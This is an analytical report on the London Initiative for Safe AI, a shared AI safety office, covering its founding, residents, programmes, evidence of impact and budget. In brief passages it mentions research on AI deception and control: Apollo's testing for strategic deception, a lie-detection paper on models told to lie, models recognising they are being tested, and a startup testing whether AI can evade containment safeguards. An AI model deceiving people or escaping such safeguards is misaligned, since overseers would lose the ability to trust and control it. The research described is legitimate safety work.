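# The London Initiative for Safe AI: its own account of its first period

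## What is LISA, and where is its account of its first period?

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office in London for people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The office houses small research organisations, training programmes and individual researchers. LISA opened it in September 2023. LISA's first period runs from then until 30 June 2024, when its first company accounts end.

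In an announcement early in 2024, Fox, Brozowski and other LISA staff called it a research centre. A year later, in an advert for a chief executive, LISA described its primary project as a co-working space. The later description is closer to what LISA did. It provided desks, meals, meeting rooms, talks and help with visas, while the researchers belonged to other organisations or had their own funding. Short-term visitors could come free. Long-term members with a place in the office, whom LISA calls residents, paid rates that varied with their circumstances.

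### How it began

LISA came out of a need for office space at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. MATS scholars did their main research in Berkeley, California, and some then continued for several months in an extension phase. MATS had started holding this phase in London before LISA existed. In October 2022, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI safety company, to provide office space and operations support for one such extension, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*. A second grant of $245,000 followed in April 2023 for the extension of the third MATS cohort, according to the funder's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*.

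That spring the MATS scholars were working from a WeWork, a commercial shared office, at Moorgate in the City of London. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a course in machine-learning engineering for AI safety, held its second run in the same offices from 22 May to 30 June, according to its impact report. ARENA's call for applicants had presented the overlap with MATS as an advantage, because participants could discuss research agendas with the scholars and see what safety work looks like in practice. The basic arrangement of trainees and researchers from separate programmes sharing a rented office was therefore in place some months before LISA opened.

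The company behind LISA was formed on 19 June 2023, while that course was still running. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry shows that it changed its name on 24 October 2023 and registered as a charity on 14 January 2025, so throughout its first period LISA was a company without share capital and not yet a charity. Until March 2024 its registered address was in Techspace, a building on Commercial Road in east London, according to Endole's company data page *Safe Ai London Ltd*.

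The September opening suited the MATS calendar. MATS had told applicants to its summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 fellows, that a four-month autumn extension would probably take place in London. It made London the default for the following winter's cohort. Looking back on the summer cohort, MATS writes that its leadership co-founded LISA to give AI safety researchers and organisations in London a dedicated space and let MATS fellows continue their projects there. By 7 November, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, were advertising ARENA's third course at LISA's offices.

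LISA and MATS overlapped in people as well as in timing. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founded both, according to MATS's staff biographies, and sat on LISA's board as unpaid directors while they ran MATS. Mike Brozowski, a co-founder and LISA's operations director, had managed MATS's business operations in London. Joe Murray, who ran the office day to day, had also worked for MATS in London. The other two members of LISA's six-person team were James Fox, the research director, who was finishing an Oxford doctorate on technical AI safety, and Nina Wolff-Ingham, the office manager, whose background was in hospitality and events. LISA's founders were in large part building an office for their own programme, so MATS's satisfaction with LISA is weaker evidence than that of an unconnected user.

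### The documents

LISA does not appear to have published an annual review or an impact report on its first period. What it said about those months lies scattered across texts with other purposes:

- The announcement of early 2024, by LISA's six staff and directors with help from its advisory board. Fox and colleagues posted it on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety writing appears, to explain the project and invite applications for membership. Fox and colleagues put a duplicate on the Effective Altruism Forum, and that copy also directs donors to LISA's fundraising page. The wording of the two has drifted apart: the forum copy has LISA "incubating" researchers and small organisations, while the LessWrong text has it accommodating professional projects.
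- A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects ask donors for money. It has no date, but LISA wrote there that two funders had paid for its first six months and that it wanted at least twelve months more, which points to the winter of 2023–24 or soon after. The proposal includes biographies of the team and a list of papers, research agendas and hires.
- Testimonials from five member organisations and programmes, which LISA published in support of the proposal. The ARENA contribution looks ahead to the course of January 2024, so the collection probably dates from late 2023. Four of the five writers sat on LISA's advisory board.
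- A strategy overview by LISA, also without a date. Its mission statement has the phrase "for the public benefit", which also stands in the charity's legal objects, so the surviving version may well be later than June 2024.
- The first company accounts, for 19 June 2023 to 30 June 2024. The company filed them on 19 March 2025, as Endole lists, to meet a legal duty.
- Short notices of grants by Open Philanthropy, the first of them for support in November 2023. They are good evidence of money. As evidence of results they add little, since Open Philanthropy describes LISA in nearly the words of LISA's own mission statement.

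LISA wrote this material to attract members and money, mostly within months of opening. It was half a year into the project and asking donors to fund the next year, so it had little reason to dwell on what went badly. Nobody could yet have known much about the things LISA most wanted to change, such as careers and research agendas, because those take years to develop.

Fox and colleagues promised regular impact analysis, in which LISA would evaluate whether its residents' work was still best supported there. If LISA did these evaluations in its first period, it does not seem to have published the results. Its early-2025 advert for a chief executive still listed impact analyses among the duties.

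### The argument for a London office

An organisation's theory of change is its explanation of how its work will lead to the result it wants. In LISA's, Fox and colleagues first argued that AI safety has no agreed framework, so researchers should pursue many different agendas at once, and that the most useful ones may not exist yet. Companies, universities and governments cover only some of these agendas. Universities would normally do such basic research, but AI was advancing too fast for them to do it alone.

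Fox and colleagues describe a pipeline from motivated newcomers to researchers who produce high-impact work. They place the bottleneck just before the final phase, where strong scholars from MATS or a relevant PhD struggle to find a post because the field has more trained people than jobs. The announcement gives no figures for this, but LISA's founders could plausibly have noticed it, since they ran MATS and watched its graduates look for work.

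Fox and colleagues also claimed, without qualification or evidence, that individuals working alone are less productive. They concluded that support should go mostly to people who already have a mentor or collaborators, with exceptions for those with an outstanding record. LISA therefore did not offer a desk to everyone who had failed to find a job.

Founders of new organisations who lack a large network find it hard to meet co-founders and first employees, and they lose research time to setting up a legal entity that can receive grants. LISA hoped to spare them the setup work through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established body receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity. Ordinary offices are also poorly suited to AI safety research, because some conversations are sensitive and a researcher may want a short talk with someone who can criticise a new idea about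 how a model works inside. Fox and colleagues said that no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals.

Why London? The announcement offers several reasons:

- It was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area with offices of all the major AI companies, among which Fox and colleagues counted Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
- It had researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California, because of visas, partners or family.
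- Visa rules were easier than in the US, which also made it a practical place for programmes with international intakes.
- The UK government had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an institute, and its officials were within half an hour of the researchers.
- Visitors from the US, Europe and the rest of the UK could reach it easily.

Despite all this, they wrote, London had seen little investment in shared infrastructure. Open Philanthropy had, however, already put about $700,000 into the London extension of MATS through Conjecture, though that money supported one programme's stay and did not create a permanent office open to others.

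LISA's case is weakest where it offers a shared office as a remedy for the shortage of jobs. An office helps with isolation, but a good researcher without a post needs a salary first. LISA planned to offer research fellowships and help young organisations that might go on to hire, but both depended on money it had yet to raise. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy also pointed out that the theory of change had no dates, did not assign tasks, and relied in its last stages on a single channel, with no alternative if that failed. None of the replies under the post addresses these points.

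### Two objections LISA raised against itself

Fox and colleagues called it a misconception that the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and other initiatives might make LISA redundant. They said the institute concentrates on evaluating the most advanced models, whereas LISA would be a place for fundamental research. They saw the two as complementary, since Apollo Research, one of LISA's residents, was a partner of the institute. More safety institutes were a good thing, in their view, and individuals should have a choice.

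The reply mostly succeeds on the institute itself. A government testing body does not provide desks for independent researchers, and testing has remained central to the institute's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its operating model still revolves around access to the most advanced models before release. However, evaluation and fundamental research were never that separate. By MATS's count, about a third of the projects in its summer 2023 cohort dealt with evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and fellows from that cohort could continue at LISA. The institute also wants the same people as LISA. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical talent into government at below private-sector salaries. LISA would not count such hiring as a loss, since it listed the institute among the employers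 that had hired its residents.

The reply about the other initiatives is weak. If choice is good in itself, that would justify any number of offices at any cost. A donor needs to know what would have happened without LISA. One possibility is that MATS and ARENA could have gone on sharing a commercial office, as they did in Moorgate. In the testimonials that LISA published, ARENA's Callum McDougall says the second course gained a great deal from sharing offices with MATS scholars and other safety organisations. That course ended before LISA opened. A dedicated office may still do better, because it is permanent and open to people outside the two programmes, but Fox and colleagues did not make the comparison.

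A harder objection is that if a few researchers account for most of the field's impact (a power law, in the announcement's terms), the best of them will all get jobs in industry anyway. Fox and colleagues had two replies. First, helping residents into safety jobs at AI companies is part of LISA's mission, and since the best people also have attractive offers outside safety, it matters that they have a good place to work in the meantime. Second, industry does not support many of the agendas that LISA wanted to see pursued.

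In its first reply, LISA accepts that the best researchers will leave and counts this as a success. This fits its two-year vision, in which alumni move into key positions in industry, universities and government. But the objection was that these people would get the jobs anyway, in which case housing them for a few months changes little. The reply also seems to conflict with the earlier claim that strong scholars cannot find posts. Both can be true if the shortage of posts affects good researchers just below the very top. Under a power law, though, their work counts for much less, so LISA's case holds only if impact is spread more evenly than that or employers are bad at spotting the best researchers.

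The second reply is stronger. Someone whose agenda no company will fund cannot pursue it by taking a company job, so an independent base could make a real difference to them. How much it helps depends on whether the neglected agendas are any good. Fox and colleagues admitted that this is hard to tell in advance and expected some of the ideas at LISA to fail. To show that LISA helped residents whose work a company would have paid for, they would have needed evidence that time there kept people in the field or got them better jobs. The announcement only names employers that hired residents.

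## Who worked at LISA, and which programmes did it host?

When Fox and colleagues announced LISA in early 2024, three organisations had teams in the office: Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact. They shared it with individual researchers and with groups of trainees who came for a few weeks or months.

### Resident organisations and individuals

Apollo Research tests AI models for strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve a goal. It also studies how models work inside (interpretability research) and advises policymakers, according to an undated job listing on Welcome to the Jungle. Apollo wanted its staff in the LISA office three to five days a week, so LISA was its main workplace at the time of the listing. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Marius Hobbhahn, who led Apollo, said the office had given it discussions over lunch and dinner, some high-quality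 talks and several research collaborations. LISA's staff also organised the food and some of the office equipment, which saved Apollo time.

Leap Labs was Jessica Rumbelow's interpretability start-up. Rumbelow valued LISA's managed office because it cut the company's operational work, and used it to find recruits. Members could often introduce one another to people in government or at other labs, which in Rumbelow's experience made outside collaboration much easier.

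BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and had more than 2,000 graduates by then. Its staff talked to the researchers around them about what the courses should achieve. When BlueDot needed extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the UK government, it found them through contacts at LISA. A civil servant collaborating with BlueDot also worked regularly from the office and could ask safety researchers questions directly.

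All three organisations mentioned having less administrative work and useful neighbours. Many serviced offices could have reduced the administrative work, but the neighbours were LISA's own contribution and depended on whom it admitted.

Fox and colleagues listed individual researchers from the universities of Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh, Imperial College London, the Montreal research institute Mila, the forecasting platform Metaculus, the AI security company Lakera, Conjecture and Anthropic, among others. These researchers were working remotely, so a listed institution may have had only one employee at LISA, and its listing does not imply an agreement between the two organisations. Other residents were independent researchers with grants. Fox and colleagues gave no headcount for any of these groups.

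### Programmes in the first period

The MATS extension brought scholars to LISA from the start. In autumn 2023 MATS had only one staff member in London and relied on LISA for office space and much of the community. That autumn the London coordinator and Ethan Perez, a MATS mentor, tried a new way of supporting scholars. The coordinator held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars to discuss progress, obstacles and computing needs, then sent Perez a written summary. Perez found the summaries so useful that MATS made these check-ins its main form of support for the next cohort.

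The extension for that next cohort ran from 1 April to 19 July 2024, so its last weeks fell just after LISA's first period. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 50 scholars applied and MATS accepted 36. Of those accepted, 56 per cent (about 20 people) worked from LISA, 11 per cent from FAR Labs, an office in Berkeley, and the rest remotely. MATS chose scholars based on their mentors' endorsements, the grades of their research plans and whether they had won outside funding, which it treated as an independent judgement of their research.

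At LISA, MATS scholars were supposed to turn their projects into publications and plan their next career step. They met their mentors less often than in Berkeley, but MATS still provided research managers, seminars, workshops and networking events. The scholars had competed for a place on MATS and then for the extension, so their good work is partly due to selection as well as to the office.

ARENA held its third course at LISA from 8 January to 2 February 2024. ARENA planned for 10 to 15 people in the office and another 20 to 40 online. Nearly 400 applied. The course had four parts, each lasting a week:

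- The basics of deep learning, which people who already knew the material could skip.
- Transformers, the design behind most language models, and ways of studying what goes on inside them.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.
- Reproducing the results of a published paper.

On most days, ARENA participants heard a short lecture and then worked through coding exercises in pairs, from about nine to five. ARENA did not pay them, but it covered meals and gave each person £500 towards travel, £1,000 towards housing and up to £500 for a visa.

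There is little record of programmes other than MATS and ARENA at LISA in these months. In their announcement, Fox and colleagues also listed LASR Labs and PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines, such as biology and the social sciences, into AI safety. But LISA named only the MATS extension and ARENA in its funding proposal. The first LASR cohort at LISA with a known date began on 1 July 2024, the day after the first period ended. Fox and colleagues may therefore have listed LASR and PIBBSS because LISA expected to host them.

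Pivotal joined the lists in 2024. Applicants to its research fellowship proposed their own topics, and Pivotal then helped them find a mentor and gave each a research manager. The fellowship covered biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as well as AI. This seems to conflict with LISA's claim to be the only London office that exclusively hosted AI safety professionals.

### Membership and admissions

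On an undated page, LISA offered four types of membership:

- **Affiliate:** access to talks, workshops and other events.
- **Visiting:** for people whose main workplace was elsewhere. They could use the communal areas, reserve a desk and join LISA's online chat.
- **Resident:** a long-term place, with a private or open-plan desk available at any hour.
- **Organisation:** for a whole team. Its staff could reserve fixed or shared desks on the same terms as residents, and the organisation could take a private room if one was free. It could also run events or seasonal programmes in the office.

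LISA's *Membership overview*, which seems to be a later version, describes only visiting and organisation membership. If LISA dropped the other two types, an independent researcher could no longer become a resident in their own right. LISA also reserved the right to withdraw membership at its sole discretion, even from a single employee of a member organisation or a single participant midway through a programme.

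LISA's research director, operations director and advisory board decided whom to admit, based on agreement with LISA's mission, research competence and cultural fit. The board's five members came from Apollo, Leap Labs, BlueDot, MATS and ARENA, so existing tenants helped to choose new ones. Residents generally needed a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and had to show humility and curiosity. LISA sought advice and references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers.

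This arrangement gave decisions to people who could judge technical work and would share an office with the newcomers. It also favoured people they already knew. Before the announcement, LISA had advertised only by word of mouth, so a capable researcher outside the MATS network might never have heard of it. The criteria did not exclude policy specialists. LISA told a commenter who worked in AI policy that it had no rigid split between technical and non-technical members.

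LISA expected many applications from researchers abroad who wanted a short-term base in London, and from people in Britain who would come in once or twice a week. This helps explain why short visits could be free while long-term members paid. LISA invited people who could not afford the fees to get in touch.

### Daily life and events

LISA provided residents with lunch, dinner, snacks, drinks, monitors and phone booths. It also offered help with accommodation and held regular social events. Fiscal sponsorship and a service for formally employing researchers on behalf of others were listed as "upcoming" in the announcement.

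The talks were open to affiliates as well as people with desks. Speakers in the early months included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Tom Everitt and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI. Two had close ties to LISA's team, as Everitt was supervising James Fox's doctorate and Nanda was a MATS mentor. MATS also held guest events in the office, where LISA's members asked the scholars about their work.

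LISA describes more events in later material. Its strategy overview mentions hackathons, discussion groups and lightning talks. Its page for programmes that might want to use its office near Old Street advertises regular lunchtime talks and a weekly breakfast club. That page has no date either, so these events may have started after June 2024.

### After June 2024

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research, formerly AI Safety Hub Labs) was a programme in which small teams wrote a research paper. Participants in the cohort that began on 1 July 2024 applied and received their offers during LISA's first period. The programme asked for strong quantitative skills and some machine learning experience, and tested applicants with a technical exercise and an interview. It did not require a research record, so participants could work at LISA without the background that LISA normally wanted from residents.

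The cohort worked full time in the office for 12 weeks, until 20 September. Participants spent the first week assessing about a dozen projects, because judging which research is promising is a skill that usually takes years to learn. They ranked their favourites, and LASR sorted the participants into teams of four, each with an experienced supervisor. The teams had the remaining 11 weeks to do the research and submit a paper to a conference or workshop, or post it as a preprint. LASR paid for travel and for lunch and dinner on weekdays. Reading groups, coding help and career coaching were optional.

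ARENA's fourth course ran from 2 September to 4 October, overlapping with the end of this cohort. ARENA expected 20 to 25 people in person, up from 10 to 15 in January, and added a week on evaluating models.

By early 2025 the office had a larger set of programmes. LISA wrote in its advert for a chief executive that it housed individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. The announcement a year earlier had named ten such affiliations, but only as examples, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth. The later figure counts institutions rather than people, and LISA did not separate residents from occasional visitors.

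The advert also added Catalyze Impact, which helps founders set up AI safety organisations. Catalyze Impact ran its pilot incubation programme in London in the winter of 2024–25 and thanked LISA's office staff for their help. Eleven organisations took part, a mix of charities and companies. Wiser Human, for example, planned to test whether an AI system could get around the safeguards meant to contain it, and TamperSec was building a secure box to protect AI hardware from physical interference. Since its announcement, LISA had wanted to help new organisations get started, and Catalyze let it do so without running the programme itself. At least four of the organisations gave London as a base, but others were in places such as Seattle, San Francisco and Germany, so the programme did not necessarily bring LISA new tenants.

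ARENA and LASR Labs were still using the office in 2026. ARENA scheduled its seventh course there from 5 January to 6 February. LASR Labs announced a 13-week round from 20 July to 16 October, and LASR Labs later took applications until 20 September for another, to begin in January 2027. LISA and its tenants have named the following groups in the office over the years:

| Date | Named by | Organisations | Programmes |
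|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Fox and colleagues | Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact | MATS extension, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS |
| Spring 2024 | LASR Labs | Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact | LASR Labs, MATS extension, PIBBSS, Pivotal |
| Mid-2024 | ARENA | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact | ARENA, LASR Labs, MATS extension, PIBBSS, Pivotal |
| Early 2025 | LISA | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact | ARENA, MATS extension, Pivotal, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Catalyze Impact |
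| Early 2026 | LASR Labs | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact | LASR Labs, ARENA, Pivotal |
| By September 2026 | LASR Labs | Apollo Research, IAPS, Tarbell | LASR Labs, ARENA, Pivotal |

These lists only give examples, so a group missing from one had not necessarily left. Leap Labs does not appear after spring 2024, and the MATS extension does not appear after early 2025. BlueDot is missing from the latest list, though it has also held hackathons at LISA, according to LISA's events calendar. Apollo is the only organisation in every row.

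The newer names do suggest a broader membership. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. LISA has also begun its own programme for people who are not researchers, the *Saturday AI Safety Studio*. Mid-career professionals from fields such as consulting, marketing and operations work in small groups on practical problems AI safety organisations face, for instance in hiring. The first session was on 9 May 2026, and each cohort has 15 places.

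## What does LISA say worked, and how strong is the evidence?

In its funding proposal, LISA pointed to five research papers, six research agendas and an unstated number of hires. It also published 16 testimonials from organisations, residents and visitors. The papers were substantial, but most of the research behind them happened before the office opened. The testimonials are better evidence that LISA helped people, though LISA chose them itself.

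### The five papers

LISA described the papers as recent work with authors "primarily working from the LISA offices". They all appeared within about two months, in September and October 2023:

- *Taken out of context* (2023), from 1 September, found that a language model could pass a test after training only on a written description of it, without any examples. This worked only when the training data included many variations of the description.
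- Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, from 15 September, split a model's internal activity into parts that were easier to interpret than those other methods found.
- Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, also from September, detected lies by asking a model unrelated yes-or-no questions afterwards. They trained the detector on one model that they had told to lie about facts, and it also worked on other models and other kinds of lies.
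- Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, from the same month, found that models trained on "A is B" do not learn "B is A". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, they taught models facts about made-up celebrities. Given only the description, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.
- McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, from October, studied one attention head, a component that moves information between words, in the small model GPT-2 Small. Its main job is to stop the model from wrongly repeating an earlier word, which explained 76.9 per cent of the head's effect.

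Other researchers soon built on this work. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the reversal problem by also training models on reversed text (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) presented the autoencoder paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

LISA's share of the credit is much less clear. Four of the five papers came out in the month that LISA opened, and papers like these take months of experiments. Two of the researchers on *The Reversal Curse* discovered the effect while working on *Taken out of context*, so work on *The Reversal Curse* must also have begun before September. The case for crediting LISA is strongest for *Copy Suppression*, in which McDougall and colleagues thank LISA for working space, but they also credit the summer 2023 MATS programme with funding and mentorship.

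Some of the credit may belong to the earlier shared workspace at Moorgate. In his testimonial, Hoagy Cunningham traces the autoencoder paper to conversations there. LISA did not say where the research for the other September papers took place, which authors it meant, or how long they had used its office.

Several people treated Moorgate as an early LISA. Cunningham called it "the previous version of LISA", and Rusheb Shah of Apollo Research wrote of "the LISA office in moorgate". Treating the two as one is reasonable if a donor wants to know whether a shared office can help researchers, but it is misleading as an account of what LISA achieved after September.

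### Agendas and hires

LISA also wrote that its residents had helped to develop six research agendas through the MATS extension:

- Using sparse autoencoders to interpret models.
- Developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training.
- Conditioning predictive models, which aims to get safe and useful work from a model by controlling what it is asked to predict.
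- Defining situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.
- Formalising natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts.
- Causal foundations, which uses models of cause and effect to define notions such as agency.

This shows that LISA housed a range of approaches, as it had intended. But "helped develop" could mean anything from starting an agenda to finishing a small project within it. The autoencoder agenda, for example, was older than LISA. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites a 2022 post on that agenda by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, as well as the 2023 paper and later work that casts doubt on the method.

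LISA said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Safety Institute and several universities had hired its residents for safety research, but it gave no names or numbers. In testimonials, Cunningham and Callum McDougall both said they had received offers from Anthropic after preparing for the interviews together in the office. McDougall was confident that he would not have received his offer without LISA's space and community.

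Cunningham and McDougall account for a large part of LISA's record. They were the lead authors of two of the five papers, received the only two outside job offers that can be matched to a name, and wrote three of the 16 testimonials. Two of the visitors' testimonials also concern them, and Cunningham worked on one of the six agendas. Because LISA lists these items separately, its early results look more widely spread than they were.

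### What people said about the office

The five organisational testimonials include a few concrete outcomes. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote that the company's first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had met in the office. The only ARENA graduates at that point had taken the course before LISA opened, so the two may have met at Moorgate. McDougall's testimonial for ARENA also lists Leap Labs among the employers of people from the second course, quite possibly referring to the same hire.

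Henry Sleight wrote for MATS that its autumn 2023 extension "would not have been possible without LISA". This is too strong, since MATS had already run extensions in London without LISA. MATS would have needed another office, where the scholars might have met fewer people outside MATS. The extension does provide good examples of what a shared office can do. One scholar took a job at a LISA member organisation, and several others began projects with members they had not worked with closely before.

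The seven individual testimonials are more personal. Simon Lermen, a MATS scholar, published a paper and worked on another project in what Lermen called one of their most productive periods. An anonymous researcher reported contacts in government, a workshop paper, a software library and new investment. Shah's short testimonial is entirely about ARENA at Moorgate.

Sohaib Imran of Lancaster University estimated that working at LISA had raised their productivity by nearly 50 per cent. Imran had been working remotely and found it much easier to concentrate around colleagues, because having them there made Imran feel accountable. The lunchtime talks on Tuesdays and Thursdays also helped. Imran was planning a paper on situational awareness.

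The number is hard to interpret because Imran did not say whether it referred to hours, finished work or something else. The comparison was also with working alone, and an ordinary office with friendly colleagues might have provided much of the same benefit. A donor deciding whether to fund an AI safety office needs to know how much more it offers than an ordinary one.

Only one writer, an anonymous MATS scholar, compared LISA with another shared workspace. The scholar found LISA much better than working at home and better than LEAH, another London office, but said personal circumstances had played a part. The scholar had written a workshop paper during the extension and was working on a larger project with other LISA members. The scholar also complained about LISA's fees, so LISA did not remove every criticism from the testimonials.

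LISA also published testimonials from four visitors. Joseph Miller of FAR AI was following up on a paper by Arthur Conmy and could ask him questions directly. Miller also had useful conversations with Cunningham about autoencoders. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, visited for several days and was impressed by the number of talented junior researchers. Neel Nanda, who had mentored McDougall and Conmy, called *Copy Suppression* a valuable contribution and was glad that LISA had hosted them. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that London needed such a space and that LISA was the only real candidate, which is a reason to support LISA but not evidence of what it achieved.

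### How much did the office help Hoagy Cunningham?

Cunningham gave the most detailed account of what would have happened without the office. In April 2023, Cunningham was a first-time independent researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, working in the British Library and hardly speaking to anyone. After moving into the Moorgate workspace, Cunningham discussed a paper on superposition, the idea that a neural network stores more concepts than it has neurons. These conversations led Cunningham to email Beren Millidge, who made the introduction to Lee Sharkey.

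Sharkey had made progress on using autoencoders to separate the concepts but did not have time to continue. Cunningham took over the work, Sharkey became Cunningham's mentor at MATS, and the paper came out in September. Anthropic's interpretability team was interested in the same method and offered Cunningham a job.

Cunningham thought that without the office, the chance of getting into MATS would have been perhaps 50 per cent and the research would probably have been much worse. Cunningham also thought a job offer in that hiring round would have been unlikely, and expected to have done another six months or so of independent research before getting one.

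On this estimate, the office probably brought Cunningham's job at Anthropic forward by about half a year, but Cunningham would have had a career in AI safety without it. The benefit is the value of those extra months at Anthropic, minus the value of the independent research Cunningham would have done instead. Without the office, the delay could have been longer, since Cunningham might have failed to get into MATS and still have had nowhere good to work. The field's progress also didn't depend entirely on Cunningham, because Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder results in 2023.

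The office, MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund all plausibly deserve credit for this success. The grant paid for Cunningham's time, the office led to the right topic and mentor, and MATS supported the project. As a made-up example, if Cunningham had an 80 per cent chance of the offer with all three and a 20 per cent chance with any one missing, then each raised the chance by 60 percentage points. Adding up those increases gives 180 points, which is more than the 80 per cent chance Cunningham had in total.

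None of the three claims is wrong by itself. If a donor is deciding whether to keep the office open, and MATS and the grant will continue either way, 60 points is the right figure. The mistake is to add the claims together, or to credit each organisation with the whole job when comparing them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. In this example, each of the three would receive an equal share. In reality, Sharkey, Millidge and above all Cunningham deserve some of the credit too.

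The effects of LISA and MATS are particularly hard to separate. Two of LISA's founders ran MATS, MATS selected many of the researchers who worked at LISA, and Moorgate was MATS's workspace at the time. Open Philanthropy funded both and could easily count one career twice if MATS lists Cunningham as a successful graduate and LISA lists the same person as a successful resident.

Even so, the story gives fairly good support to one part of LISA's case, the value of opening an office to people from outside a programme. Cunningham was not yet a MATS scholar in April 2023, and got the idea for the project because the office let in someone from outside the programme. LISA was set up to do this on a larger scale.

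### Can testimonials settle the question?

The main problem is selection bias. LISA could choose whom to ask and what to publish, and people the office hadn't helped had little reason to write. Four of the five organisational testimonials came from advisory board members, who LISA says in the announcement had contributed significantly to its founding. The fifth came from Will Saunter of BlueDot Impact, which also had someone on the board. These writers knew the office well, but they were partly judging their own project.

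LISA also never reported how many people used the office, how many looked for a job or how many found one. Two offers from Anthropic would be impressive among ten jobseekers but less so among a hundred. Since LISA admitted people with strong records or references, many of them would probably have done well anywhere.

A new organisation still has good reasons to rely on such evidence. LISA had been open for only a few months, and donors would have learned very little from a formal trial with a few dozen researchers. Detailed stories can at least show how an office might help, and readers can check some of the details. Cunningham's account of how a conversation led to a mentor and then to a paper is more informative than a high satisfaction score would have been.

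But LISA could have gathered better evidence without a formal trial by asking every resident the same questions on arrival and departure, and publishing the number of replies. About 20 of the 36 scholars in MATS's spring 2024 extension worked from LISA, so MATS could have compared their papers and jobs with those of the remote scholars. That comparison would not have been entirely fair, since scholars with different needs may have chosen different places, but it would have been better than none.

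### ARENA's later surveys

ARENA has since published fuller evidence about courses at LISA. Its impact reports use four criteria: finding good participants, teaching them technical skills, introducing them to the AI safety community and speeding up their move into AI safety careers. From 2025, ARENA asked participants about the same skills before the course and on its last day. It also collected short daily feedback and counted the themes in written answers.

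| Course | Dates | Participants | Value of being at LISA, out of 10 | Estimated time to learn the material alone | Safety jobs confirmed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | September–October 2024 | 33 | 8.9 | 10.2 weeks | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 28 | 9.6 | 9.3 weeks | 8 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 9.7 | 10.8 weeks | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | 9.9 | 9.4 weeks | None reported |
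| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 9.4 | 9.6 weeks | 6 |

Participants in the 2026 summer course rated their skill in interpreting models at an average of 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 6.4 afterwards. Their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluating language models. They thought the four weeks of taught material would have taken them more than twice as long to learn on their own.

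These reports cover whole cohorts, including less happy participants, which makes them more useful than hand-picked testimonials. Four participants in summer 2026 said the office had become so congested that it affected their concentration. ARENA published this even though LISA's average rating was still very high.

The numbers measure confidence, and people who have just spent five weeks on a free course with new friends may rate themselves generously. Some participants in the autumn 2025 course said they had not known enough at the start to judge their own skills. ARENA therefore asked the next cohort how accurate their first ratings had been, and roughly equal shares thought those ratings had been too high, too low and about right. This makes a large bias in one direction less likely, but the check still relies on self-assessment.

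The most relevant figure for LISA is the rating of its environment. Most participants had never taken ARENA anywhere else, so they could not compare LISA with another office. ARENA also had close ties to LISA. James Fox, LISA's research director in its early months, directed the autumn 2024 course and advised on the later ones. All five courses took place after the first period, by which time LISA had a bigger office with around 80 to 100 people in it, by ARENA's count. The January 2024 course had only 11 in-person participants.

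The career results also need care. Most of the eight people with confirmed jobs in spring 2025 had their offers before they arrived, as did all six in summer 2026. Another six people in the summer 2026 group were being considered for jobs, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and LISA. ARENA called these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had been hired yet.

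## What did LISA cost, what fell short, and which plans were carried out?

LISA asked donors for up to $3.74 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grants seem to have roughly covered the smallest of LISA's three proposed budgets. LISA also charged residents fees to help meet its costs, and at least one resident thought the fees kept people away. LISA moved to a larger office as planned and has since agreed to lease a far larger one, but there is little sign of the research fellowships it hoped to offer.

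### The budget

In its funding proposal, LISA set out three budgets so that donors could choose to fund only part of the plan. Each budget assumes an office with room for 120 researchers.

| Tier | What it would pay for | Cost per year | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff wages and minimal office functions | $1.22 million | $10,200 |
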